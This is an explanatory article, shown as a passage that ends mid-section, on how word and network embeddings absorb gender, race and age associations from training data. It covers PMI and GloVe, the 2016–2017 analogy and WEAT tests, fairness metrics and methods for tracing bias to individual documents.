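# Bias that word and graph embeddings inherit from their training data, and the audits that detect it

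## How words and networks are turned into vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, a document or a member of a network. Similar items get similar vectors, so a search engine can match a query about "physicians" with a page that mentions only "doctors", and a social network can suggest a contact a user has never looked up. The numbers come from large collections of human writing or records of who knows whom, which contain regularities about gender, race and age. Since 2016 researchers have shown that the same regularities appear in the vectors. They have built tests to measure the effect and methods to reduce it, and have audited hiring and search systems that rely on embeddings.

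The numbers in a word embedding are learned from text. The method builds on an observation by linguists in the 1950s that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), illustrates this with "ongchoi", a word few English readers know. Someone who sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", words that also occur near "spinach" and "chard", will guess correctly that it is a leafy green. This inference needs no dictionary or human labels. Training doesn't need them either, because a prediction about whether "jam" occurs near "apricot", for example, can be checked against the text itself. Jurafsky and Martin call this self-supervision.

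### From counts to vectors

The simplest way to build a vector for a word is to count the words that appear near it. The table shows how many times each of four words appeared near each of five context words in Wikipedia.

| | pie | sugar | result | data | computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 486 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 85 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 3,447 |
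| information | 5 | 13 | 378 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 7,703 |
| Total | 512 | 61 | 473 | 5,673 | 4,997 | 11,716 |

A full table has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and each row is already a crude vector. Raw counts favour common words, though. "The" stands near almost everything, so its counts carry little information. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

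PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all counts in the cell for word w and context c, while P(w) and P(c) are the shares in that cell's row and column. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to the same textbook, works through the formula as if these few words were the entire language. "Cherry" accounts for 486 of the 11,716 counts and "pie" for 512, so they would occur together about 21 times by chance. They actually occur together 442 times, nearly 21 times as often, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 4.38. "Cherry" and "computer" would occur together about 207 times by chance but do so only twice, which gives −6.7. Negative values are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous, so practitioners usually replace them with zero.

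After that step "cherry" has the vector (4.38, 3.30, 0, 0, 0) and "strawberry" has (4.10, 5.51, 0, 0, 0). The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors, which would otherwise give frequent words higher scores. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the two fruits it is 36.1 / (5.48 × 6.87), or 0.96. "Cherry" and "digital" have no non-zero entries in the same position, so they score 0.

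"Digital" and "information" have a similarity of only 0.08, which looks wrong, and Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for the same pair using raw counts for three of the contexts. The value is low because those two words supply 95 per cent of all the counts in the toy table. They therefore largely set the chance level themselves, and their many co-occurrences with "computer" and "data" barely exceed it. With the rest of the vocabulary in the table, those co-occurrences should stand out again. Small counts cause a different distortion, because PMI generally inflates the scores of rare pairs. The highest score in the table, 5.51 for "strawberry" and "sugar", rests on 19 co-occurrences. One common remedy is to raise the context counts to the power 0.75 before computing P(c), which slightly increases the estimated probability of rare contexts.

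### Word2vec and GloVe

Rows of this kind are very long and consist mostly of zeros. Short vectors of 50 to 1,000 numbers work better in practice, and two programs made them quick to compute. The first was word2vec, developed at Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) reports learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling, an efficient training rule for skip-gram, word2vec's best-known method. Training starts from random numbers and moves through the text word by word. Each step raises the dot product between a word's vector and those of its real neighbours, and lowers it for a few words drawn at random. In effect, this trains a simple classifier to tell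 real neighbours from random ones using only dot products.

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from a complete table of how often each pair of words occurs near each other. It fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of the pair's count. The fit minimises the squared error over all pairs that occur, giving rare pairs less weight.

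In a corpus of six billion words, Pennington and colleagues found "solid" 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" less than a tenth as likely. "Water" was about equally likely near either. Logarithms turn such ratios into differences, so the vector for "ice" minus the vector for "steam" points towards "solid" and away from "gas". Similarly, if "nurse" occurs near "she" more often than near "he" in a corpus, the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he" points towards "nurse".

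The learned vectors are closely related to the co-occurrence counts. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly compresses a table of PMI values, each lowered by the same constant. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017) build on this result in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* that the table of counts is a sum over documents. A word's vector therefore reflects which words appear near it in the corpus, and each document that contains the word contributes to the counts behind that vector.

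### Vectors for the members of a network

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them. In a friendship network, the nodes are people and each edge is a friendship. Skip-gram trains on sentences, which a graph doesn't have, so *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) uses random walks instead. A random walk starts at a node and keeps stepping to a randomly chosen neighbour until it reaches a set length. DeepWalk starts several walks at every node and trains skip-gram on them, treating each walk as a sentence and each node as a word.

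Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all know one another, Dan, Eva and Finn all know one another, and the only friendship between the two trios joins Cleo and Dan. One walk might read "Ana, Cleo, Dan, Eva". Qiu and colleagues proved that for long walks DeepWalk, too, compresses a table of the PMI kind, and that the links alone determine its entries. Within a window of T steps, nodes i and j meet more often than chance by the factor

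(vol / T) × [ P₁(i→j) + … + P_T(i→j) ] / d_j

where vol is twice the number of edges, P_r(i→j) is the probability that a walk from i stands at j after r steps, and d_j is the number of j's links. The example has seven edges, so vol is 14. With a window of two steps, Ana and Ben get (14/2) × (1/2 + 1/6) / 2, or 2.3 times chance. Ana and Dan get 0.39 times chance, and Ana and Eva never meet. Training therefore tends to pull the two trios apart, although nobody labelled them.

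*node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) made the walk adjustable. When a walk has just moved from node t to node v, node2vec gives weight 1/p to returning to t, weight 1 to any neighbour of v that is also a neighbour of t, and weight 1/q to v's other neighbours. A large q tends to keep the walk near t, and a small q lets it move further away. DeepWalk is the case p = q = 1. The engineer who sets p and q partly decides which nodes count as similar. Grover and Leskovec tried node2vec on the 77 characters of *Les Misérables*, with an edge between any two who appear together. With q at 0.5, the vectors grouped characters who share a subplot, and with q at 2 they grouped characters by role, such as those who link subplots.

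Node vectors can also reveal people's interests. On a network of 10,312 bloggers, Grover and Leskovec trained a classifier on the vectors and declared interests of half the bloggers, then predicted the interests of the rest. Node2vec reached an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false labels) of 0.26, averaged over 39 interests, against 0.21 for DeepWalk and 0.04 for an older method, spectral clustering. These scores are low in absolute terms, but the vectors were built only from social links. Node2vec is still in use, and *Network geometry of the Drosophila brain* (2026) applies it, among other tools, to the fruit fly's nervous system. *Fairness in Graph Machine Learning*, a tutorial by Dong, Kose and colleagues, classes DeepWalk and node2vec as shallow methods, in contrast to graph neural networks, which also use the nodes' own features.

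### Static, contextual and document vectors

Word2vec and GloVe produce static vectors, one for each word in the vocabulary, so "mouse" has the same vector whether the text is about rodents or computers. Language models such as BERT produce contextual vectors, which differ from one occurrence of a word to the next because the model computes each one from the surrounding sentence. Students still usually start with static vectors. For example, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still places the chapter on embeddings before the one on transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

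Search systems now mostly need one vector for a whole passage. *What are word embeddings?* (Foster, 2026), a post on the site of the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI, describes how software cuts a document into chunks and sends them to an embedding model, which returns a few thousand numbers for each. The search system embeds the user's query in the same way and ranks the chunks by their similarity to it, typically cosine similarity. With static vectors, an investigator looking for bias can look up a first name and measure its distance from "engineer". But a document vector for a résumé combines the name with the degrees, the employers and the choice of verbs, so the investigator has to edit the résumé and observe how its score changes.

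### What "bias" means here

Researchers use the word "bias" in several senses, and disputes often start when two people mean different things by it. In statistics and machine learning, a bias can be any regularity that makes one outcome more expected than another. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post that announced one of the first tests of word vectors, uses the term in this "morally neutral" way. In this sense, bias includes harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasantness; facts about the world, such as the share of women in an occupation, even where they reflect past injustice; and prejudices that society rejects. The post argues that an algorithm has no good way to tell these apart, so removing bias from vectors also removes meaning.

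In the comments, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that "male" may correlate with "doctor" without being part of what "doctor" means. Joanna Bryson, a co-author of the underlying paper, replied that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use, so a gendered association is part of the word's meaning. On Daumé's view, the association is a fact about the corpus that one could remove without changing what the word means. This disagreement bears on whether anyone should edit the vectors at all.

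A stereotype, which is narrower than a regularity, is a general belief about a group that people apply to its individual members. Most nurses are women, which is a regularity, but assuming that a particular nurse is a woman is stereotyping. Unequal treatment occurs when a person or a system handles people differently because of their group. The resulting harm takes two forms, a distinction Jurafsky and Martin credit to Kate Crawford and to Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. In allocational harm, a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly, as when a search for programmers ranks documents with women's names lower. In representational harm, a system demeans or ignores a group. Such neglect can start in routine data preparation. Mikolov and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in their training data, so a surname that rare would have had no vector.

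### Measuring bias and unequal treatment

Researchers call a characteristic such as gender, race or age a sensitive attribute when unequal treatment based on it is a concern. Intrinsic measures of bias test the vectors themselves. For example, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares how strongly two sets of words are associated with two other sets. Downstream measures test the decisions or rankings of a system that uses the vectors. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because a system may not use an association in its vectors, or may rely heavily on it. Princeton CITP favoured leaving the representation of language alone and controlling how a system acts on it.

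Two downstream conditions recur throughout the literature. Write S for the group, Y = 1 for a person who is in fact qualified and Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision. Demographic parity, which Dong and colleagues trace to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2012, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Equal opportunity, from Moritz Hardt and colleagues in 2016, requires equal rates among the qualified only:

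P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1)

In each case the measure of unfairness is the absolute difference between the two sides. Take ten applicants for a job, five women and five men. Two of the women and four of the men are qualified. An employer could choose whom to interview in any of these ways:

| Choice | Women invited | Men invited | Qualified women invited | Qualified men invited | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
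|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Choice A invites all the qualified applicants and no one else, but fails demographic parity. Choice B equalises the rates by inviting one unqualified woman and leaving out one qualified man. Choice C satisfies both conditions but is arguably the worst of the three, since it passes over a qualified woman in favour of an unqualified one and turns away two qualified men. C fails a stricter condition, equality of odds, which also compares the rates at which unqualified people are invited, here one in three for women and none for men. All the conditions except demographic parity require a reliable record of who is qualified. If that record comes from earlier hiring decisions, a system can fully satisfy equal opportunity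 and still repeat the errors in those decisions.

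## The first tests for stereotypes in word vectors, 2016 to 2017

In 2016, two research groups working separately tested pretrained word vectors for stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues looked for gender in the geometry of the vectors. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted a psychological test of people into a statistical test of bias in word vectors.

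### Analogies from news text

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose a word2vec embedding that Google had trained on news articles and released publicly. It represents each of 3 million English words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. Professional journalists wrote many of the articles, so one might have expected the embedding to contain few stereotypes.

Word vectors can solve analogy puzzles by arithmetic. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so a program that computes "king" − "man" + "woman" and looks up the nearest word finds "queen". The same calculation completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to x" with "nurse".

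A few striking examples don't show how common such pairs are. The researchers therefore wrote a program that searches the vocabulary for pairs of words x and y that differ in the way "she" differs from "he". It scores each pair as follows:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x is nearly parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The condition on |x − y| keeps the two words close in meaning. All vectors have length 1, so a distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Without such a limit, one very feminine word, "her", would be the highest-scoring match for most of the vocabulary.

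Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged each of the 150 best-scoring pairs. At least half of the workers called 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king" or "convent" and "monastery". At least half called 29 pairs (19 per cent) stereotyped, including "nurse" and "surgeon", "giggle" and "chuckle", and "cupcakes" and "pizzas". In an earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), the same five researchers had collected judgments on 1,000 pairs. Of those judgments, 21 per cent were "stereotyped" and 32 per cent were "nonsensical", so the method also produces a lot of noise. Later researchers disputed what such analogies prove, partly because the usual method for solving them cannot return a word that appears in the question.

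### A direction for gender

A more direct approach is to measure where a single word lies on the line from "he" to "she". The historian Ben Schmidt did this in *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015), using word2vec trained on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. Schmidt subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and found that "ditzy", "flighty" and "goddess" lay far towards the female end and "jerk" far towards the male end. Schmidt also matched words that differed mainly in gender, and found that the male counterpart of "goddess" was "genius", a more valuable compliment for an academic.

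Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on the same line by projection, which measures how far a vector w extends along it:

projection of w = w · (she − he) / |she − he|

The occupations nearest to "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those nearest to "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". American crowd workers rated the same occupations as female-stereotyped, male-stereotyped or neutral, and their ratings had only a moderate rank correlation (0.51) with the occupations' projections onto the she-he axis. Projections from the news vectors had a much higher rank correlation (0.81) with projections from GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the pattern is not limited to one corpus or one program.

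Counting phrases would make nursing look like a male job, because "male nurse" is several times as frequent as "female nurse". Writers mostly mention a nurse's gender when it is unexpected. In the vectors, however, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", because an embedding also uses all the other words around "nurse", many of which appear near words for women.

Any single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender. "Man" can mean a male person or humanity in general, and it can also be used as an exclamation or a verb. The researchers tried ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. For each pair, they checked whether words that crowd workers considered female lay closer to the female word, and words considered male closer to the male word. On words that have a gender by definition, such as "waitress", accuracy ranged from 75 per cent for Mary–John to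 93 per cent for daughter–son and herself–himself. On stereotyped words, such as "sewing", it ranged from 75 to 91 per cent.

To combine the ten pairs, they first subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its vectors, which removes what "daughter" and "son" have in common and leaves two opposite vectors. They then computed the first principal component, the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. This direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs, and for far more than the top component of ten random vectors does. The researchers called it the gender direction, g.

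Bolukbasi and colleagues counted a word's projection on g as bias only if the word ought to be gender-neutral. "Sister" should lie towards the female end because being female is part of its definition, but "nurse" names a job that anyone can hold, so they counted any lean in its vector as bias. To decide which words ought to be neutral, the team went through dictionary definitions and picked out 218 gender-specific words from a vocabulary of 26,377, then trained a classifier to extend the list to all 3 million entries. They treated all other words as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective: nursing as a profession is neutral, for instance, but nursing a baby is not.

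With N as the set of neutral words, they defined the direct bias of an embedding as an average:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over the words w in N

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. Each word counts in proportion to its lean when c = 1, while any lean counts as 1 when c = 0. The strict setting, c = 0, suits cases where a tiny preference can decide the outcome. The researchers imagined a search engine ranking the web pages of two computer science students, identical except that one student is called John and the other Mary. If "John" is slightly closer to "computer science", John's page comes first. The researchers said in the workshop paper that they did not know whether any major search engine used embeddings.

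For 327 occupations and c = 1, the direct bias was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took as confirmation that many occupations lean substantially toward one gender. A random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with the gender direction g, so the occupations lean, on average, less than twice as far as chance would produce. The stereotypes are much clearer in the order of the occupations, which runs from "homemaker" to "maestro", than in this average.

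Gender can also affect how close two neutral words are. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", possibly because both words are associated with women. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, the researchers removed the component along g from both vectors, rescaled them to length 1 and measured the similarity again. The proportion by which it falls is the indirect bias, β. For example, if two words have a similarity of 0.30 and each has a component of 0.30 along g, gender contributes 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 to the dot product, which leaves 0.21. Rescaling divides this by 0.91 and gives 0.23. The similarity has fallen by 0.07, so β is 0.07 / 0.30, or about 23 per cent.

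For "softball", β, the share of similarity due to gender, was 67 per cent with "receptionist", 38 per cent with "homemaker", 35 per cent with "waitress" and −1 per cent with "pitcher". Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that gender largely explains the first three similarities, but it accounts for more than half of the similarity only for "receptionist". They also tried a direction for race, from "whites" to "minorities". The occupations nearest to "whites" included "parliamentarian" and "lawyer", and those nearest to "minorities" included "butler" and "footballer". They left a proper measurement of racial bias to later work. The second half of their paper proposed a way to remove gender bias from the vectors.

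### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues' method requires only lists of words, not a direction for gender or race. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the IAT, a participant sorts words as quickly as possible with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairing, and most people become slower. Bryson warned in a blog post against summarising this as "people find flowers more pleasant than insects", because the test only compares the two complete pairings and doesn't measure any part of them separately.

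The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X might contain technical occupations and Y caring ones, with male words in A and female words in B. Each concept gets a whole list because most words have several meanings, which makes comparisons between single words unreliable. The first step gives every target word w an association score:

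s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score places w closer to A, and a negative score places it closer to B. The test statistic compares the two target sets:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size, d, uses averages and divides by the standard deviation of the scores:

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

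Here is an invented case. Let X be "engineer" and "programmer", with scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and let Y be "nurse" and "librarian", with scores of −0.10 and −0.20. The test statistic is 0.50 − (−0.30), or 0.80. The two means are 0.25 and −0.15, so they differ by 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.206, which gives an effect size of 0.40 / 0.206, or 1.94. (Dividing by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation would give 1.68.)

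A permutation test then asks whether the difference could be an accident of how the words fall into two sets. It pools the target words, splits them in every possible way into two equal sets and computes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a statistic at least as large as the real one. Four words can form only six such splits:

| Words in the first set | Words in the second set | Test statistic |
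|---|---|---|
| engineer, programmer | nurse, librarian | 0.80 |
| engineer, nurse | programmer, librarian | 0.20 |
| engineer, librarian | programmer, nurse | 0.00 |
| programmer, nurse | engineer, librarian | 0.00 |
| programmer, librarian | engineer, nurse | −0.20 |
| nurse, librarian | engineer, programmer | −0.80 |

The real split gives the highest value, so the p-value is one in six, or 0.17, which is the lowest possible with two words in each set. (The published formula counts only splits that exceed the real statistic, which would give a p-value of zero here, but the accompanying text also counts ties.) With three words in each set there are 20 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With eight there are 12,870, so the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

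For two sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2, because moving the sets further apart also increases the standard deviation in the denominator. The usual labels for effect sizes, where 0.8 counts as large, come from studies that use a different denominator, so their effect sizes have no such limit. Because d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, it can be high even when the differences in cosine are very small. In the example, dividing all four scores by 100 would leave d at 1.94.

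### What the test found

Caliskan and colleagues used existing GloVe vectors, which GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The vectors have 300 dimensions and cover 2.2 million distinct tokens. Reusing them left the researchers fewer choices that could influence the result, and it meant that any bias they found was already present in vectors that others were using.

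The word lists came from published psychological studies. Some of the African-American names in the original IAT were too rare in the web text, so the researchers dropped them and an equal number of randomly chosen European-American names, leaving 32 in each group. The table gives the effect sizes for people in the original studies, for the GloVe vectors, and for the same Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. In each row, the first target is associated with the first attribute.

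| Targets | Attributes | People | GloVe, web text | word2vec, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
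| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Every GloVe result is in the same direction as the human result, and the weakest has a p-value of 0.018. Names from Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's résumé experiment gave effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 with two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

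The news vectors give results close to those of the web vectors for flowers, instruments and gender, but not for race or age. The effect for African-American names falls by more than half, and the one for old people's names disappears, with a p-value of 0.57. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the news corpus is much smaller, at about 100 billion tokens, so uncommon names have noisier vectors. Journalists may also write about these groups differently from other people on the web. The comparison cannot show why the results differ, because the corpus and the training program both changed.

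The table's two columns can show whether associations in people and vectors run in the same direction, but Caliskan and colleagues rule out reading 1.81 against 0.72 as proof that the vectors are more sexist than the public. The effect size and p-value reflect variation among people and among their responses in an IAT, but variation among words in WEAT. An embedding is a single object built from the writing of millions of people, so WEAT measures something like their average association and cannot measure how they differ. Those writers are also not a representative sample of any population. In her *faq for our semantics paper* (2017), Bryson compares the embedding to the group of people who take an IAT, because each is what the test examines.

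The two famous papers were not clearly the first. Bryson lists a 2012 conference paper that modelled results from the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with counts of short word sequences. She also lists a study of the IAT and word embeddings that the journal *Cognition* put online a few days before *Science* published the article by Caliskan and colleagues in April 2017.

Researchers still run the test on current models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. It compared 20 synthetic job postings with agentic wording, which stresses traits such as drive and independence, to 20 with communal wording, which stresses care and cooperation. The agentic postings lay closer to male terms, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The study treats this as indirect support for its main experiments,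 which used different models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) measured gender associations in 12 models, from word2vec to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and treated each model as one observation so that its conclusions would not rest on a single embedding.

The associations that WEAT found in 2017 have also become a standard for judging new measures, and a measure that misses them now looks insensitive. *RPAM* (2026) introduced a measure of association for language models and checked it against this standard. The measure found all the WEAT associations in GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral.

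### Checking the vectors against facts

Some of the associations in the table are matters of taste or prejudice, but others might be accurate. Caliskan and colleagues built a companion, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), to check vectors against statistics. It takes a single set of target words, each with a known number attached, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. Each word gets a score:

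s(w, A, B) = [ mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B ] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

Each word's score is its WEAT association score divided by the standard deviation of its similarities to the attribute words. A regression then tests whether these scores predict the known number for each word.

For occupations, set A contained eight female words, such as "woman" and "she", and set B contained eight male ones. The percentages of women in each occupation came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2015. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so the researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations they could not shorten this way. Across the remaining 50 occupations, the correlation between the scores and women's share of the jobs was 0.90.

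A second check used 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly, Jamie and Taylor, with figures from the 1990 US census. Some names, such as Will, are also ordinary words, so the researchers first removed the 20% of candidate names whose vectors were least typical of names. The correlation was 0.84, weaker than in the first check, and they suggested that the age of the census data might explain the difference.

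A correlation of 0.90 means that the scores account for 81 per cent of the variation in women's share. It does not show that the vectors give the right size for the gender gap, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The result also comes from one country's workforce and from words chosen partly because they were single words.

The figure is still much higher than the 0.51 correlation that Bolukbasi and colleagues found between their projections and the crowd's stereotypes. The two studies used different occupations, vectors and kinds of correlation, so the gap is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that much of the gender lean in occupation words follows who does the job.

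A gender association that is accurate on average can still be wrong about individuals. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", and at the time Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire" into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse". Caliskan and colleagues (2016), in a longer draft with the same title, tested all 50 occupations. Google Translate used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender score of the occupation's vector predicted the choice almost perfectly. It could therefore use "he" in every sentence about an occupation with only a modest majority of men.

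### Accurate and objectionable associations

The results include every kind of bias that the Princeton CITP post distinguished: the harmless preference for flowers, the facts about who works as a nurse, and the prejudice against African-American names. The scores for flowers (1.50) and European-American names (1.41) are similar, so a person has to know the history behind them to tell which is objectionable.

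The published article keeps "bias" as the neutral term and adds two narrower ones. A bias is "stereotyped" when it comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and an action based on such a bias is "prejudiced". Under these definitions, a correct statistic can still lead to a prejudiced decision. The draft's example is the gender associations of occupations, which would do harm in software that rates job applicants but would be the right information for a historian inferring from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

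The draft also argued that nobody can make a permanent list of which associations are prejudices, because societies disagree and change their minds. One of its examples is the stigma of mental illness compared with physical illness. It even claimed that "bias is meaning", a phrase that the article in *Science* dropped. Like Princeton CITP, both versions recommend explicit rules for how a system acts. Bryson's example is the predictive text on a phone, which learns from what people write but never suggests certain offensive words, because its designers programmed that exception separately.

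Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that a gender association could be a useful statistic in some applications. But they advised erring on the side of neutrality and using vectors without the association, given the risk that software would amplify stereotypes. The two groups mostly agreed about what the vectors contain, but disagreed about whether the engineer who publishes an embedding or the engineer who builds a product with it should deal with the problem. Dealing with it before publication covers all users, but the publisher doesn't know what they will do with the vectors. Product engineers do know, but they may never check for bias.

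The factual test also led to a misunderstanding. Bryson reported that someone had told her the study proved prejudices true, and she replied that it did not. For example, people associate "good" with the right hand and "bad" with the left because of older beliefs, though nothing about left hands justifies this. She explained the results on names similarly, suggesting that the names of whichever group dominates a culture may come to occur near pleasant words. The occupation scores match labour statistics, but Caliskan and colleagues had no comparable fact for checking the pleasantness of a name.

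Caliskan and colleagues also suggested that if word patterns alone can produce these associations in a program, they might do the same in a child learning to speak. They proposed this as a null hypothesis, meaning that researchers should check how much of a prejudice could come from language before explaining it by malice or institutions. Their experiment involved no children, and Bryson was explicit that it shows only that people could learn prejudice this way, not that they do.

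## How a corpus passes its bias to word vectors, 2018 to 2026

The tests of 2016 and 2017 detected stereotypes in word vectors but could not trace them to particular passages in the training corpus. One group of researchers has since found a way to estimate how much each document contributes to a bias score. Others have compared vectors with census and survey data to see whether the associations match the society that produced the text.

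### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to measure what a newspaper article contributes to a bias score is to remove it, train new vectors on the remaining text and subtract the new score from the old one. Brunet and colleagues call the result the article's differential bias:

differential bias of document k = B(w) − B(w̃)

Brunet and colleagues compare the bias B of word vectors w, trained on the full corpus, with that of vectors w̃, trained on the corpus without document k. In their experiments, B is the WEAT effect size. A newspaper archive can hold more than a million articles, and retraining once for each is not feasible, so they found a way to estimate the result for GloVe without retraining.

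Their method starts from the table of co-occurrence counts. Because the table is a sum over documents, subtracting one document's counts gives exactly the table that GloVe would have used without it. The harder part is to estimate how the vectors would respond. GloVe gives every word i a vector w_i and every neighbouring word j a second vector u_j, and it minimises this error:

Σ f(X_ij) × (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij)², summed over all pairs i, j

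X_ij is the number of times the two words occur near each other, and b_i and c_j are constants. The weight f rises with X_ij until X_ij reaches 100, then stays at 1.

Statisticians use influence functions to approximate how a best-fitting solution shifts when a small part of the data changes. Applied to all of GloVe's numbers at once, this would mean working with a matrix of about 86 million rows and columns for the larger of the two corpora in the study. Brunet and colleagues simplified the problem by holding the neighbour vectors and the constants fixed. Each word's vector then depends only on that word's own row of counts, and the huge matrix splits into separate blocks of 200 by 200, one for each word. The estimate for a single word is:

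w̃_i ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹ × (change in g_i), where H_i = 2 Σ f(X_ij) u_j u_jᵀ, summed over j

The gradient, g_i, measures how the error for word i changes when its vector moves slightly. Deleting the document changes the gradient, so the old vector no longer fits best. H_i measures how fast the gradient changes as the vector moves, so multiplying the change in the gradient by the inverse of H_i gives the distance to the new best fit.

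In a toy case with one-number vectors and the constants ignored, "he" has the neighbour vector 1 and "she" has −1. If "astronomy" occurs 200 times near "he" and 100 times near "she", its best-fitting value is half the natural logarithm of 200/100, or 0.35. Deleting a document that contains 20 of the 200 occurrences near "he" changes the gradient by 2 × ln(200/180), or 0.21. Because H is 4, the value for "astronomy" falls by 0.21/4, or 0.05. If the word were ten times as common, with counts of 2,000 and 1,000, it would start from the same value, but the same deletion would lower it by only 0.005.

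WEAT uses a short list of words, so for each document the program recomputes only the vectors of the test words that occur in it, then recalculates the effect size.

### How few articles it takes

Brunet and colleagues tried the method on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia (about 17 million words) and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 (about 976 million words). They ran two WEATs on each corpus. One compares science and arts words by their association with male and female words, and the other compares musical instruments and weapons by their association with pleasant and unpleasant words.

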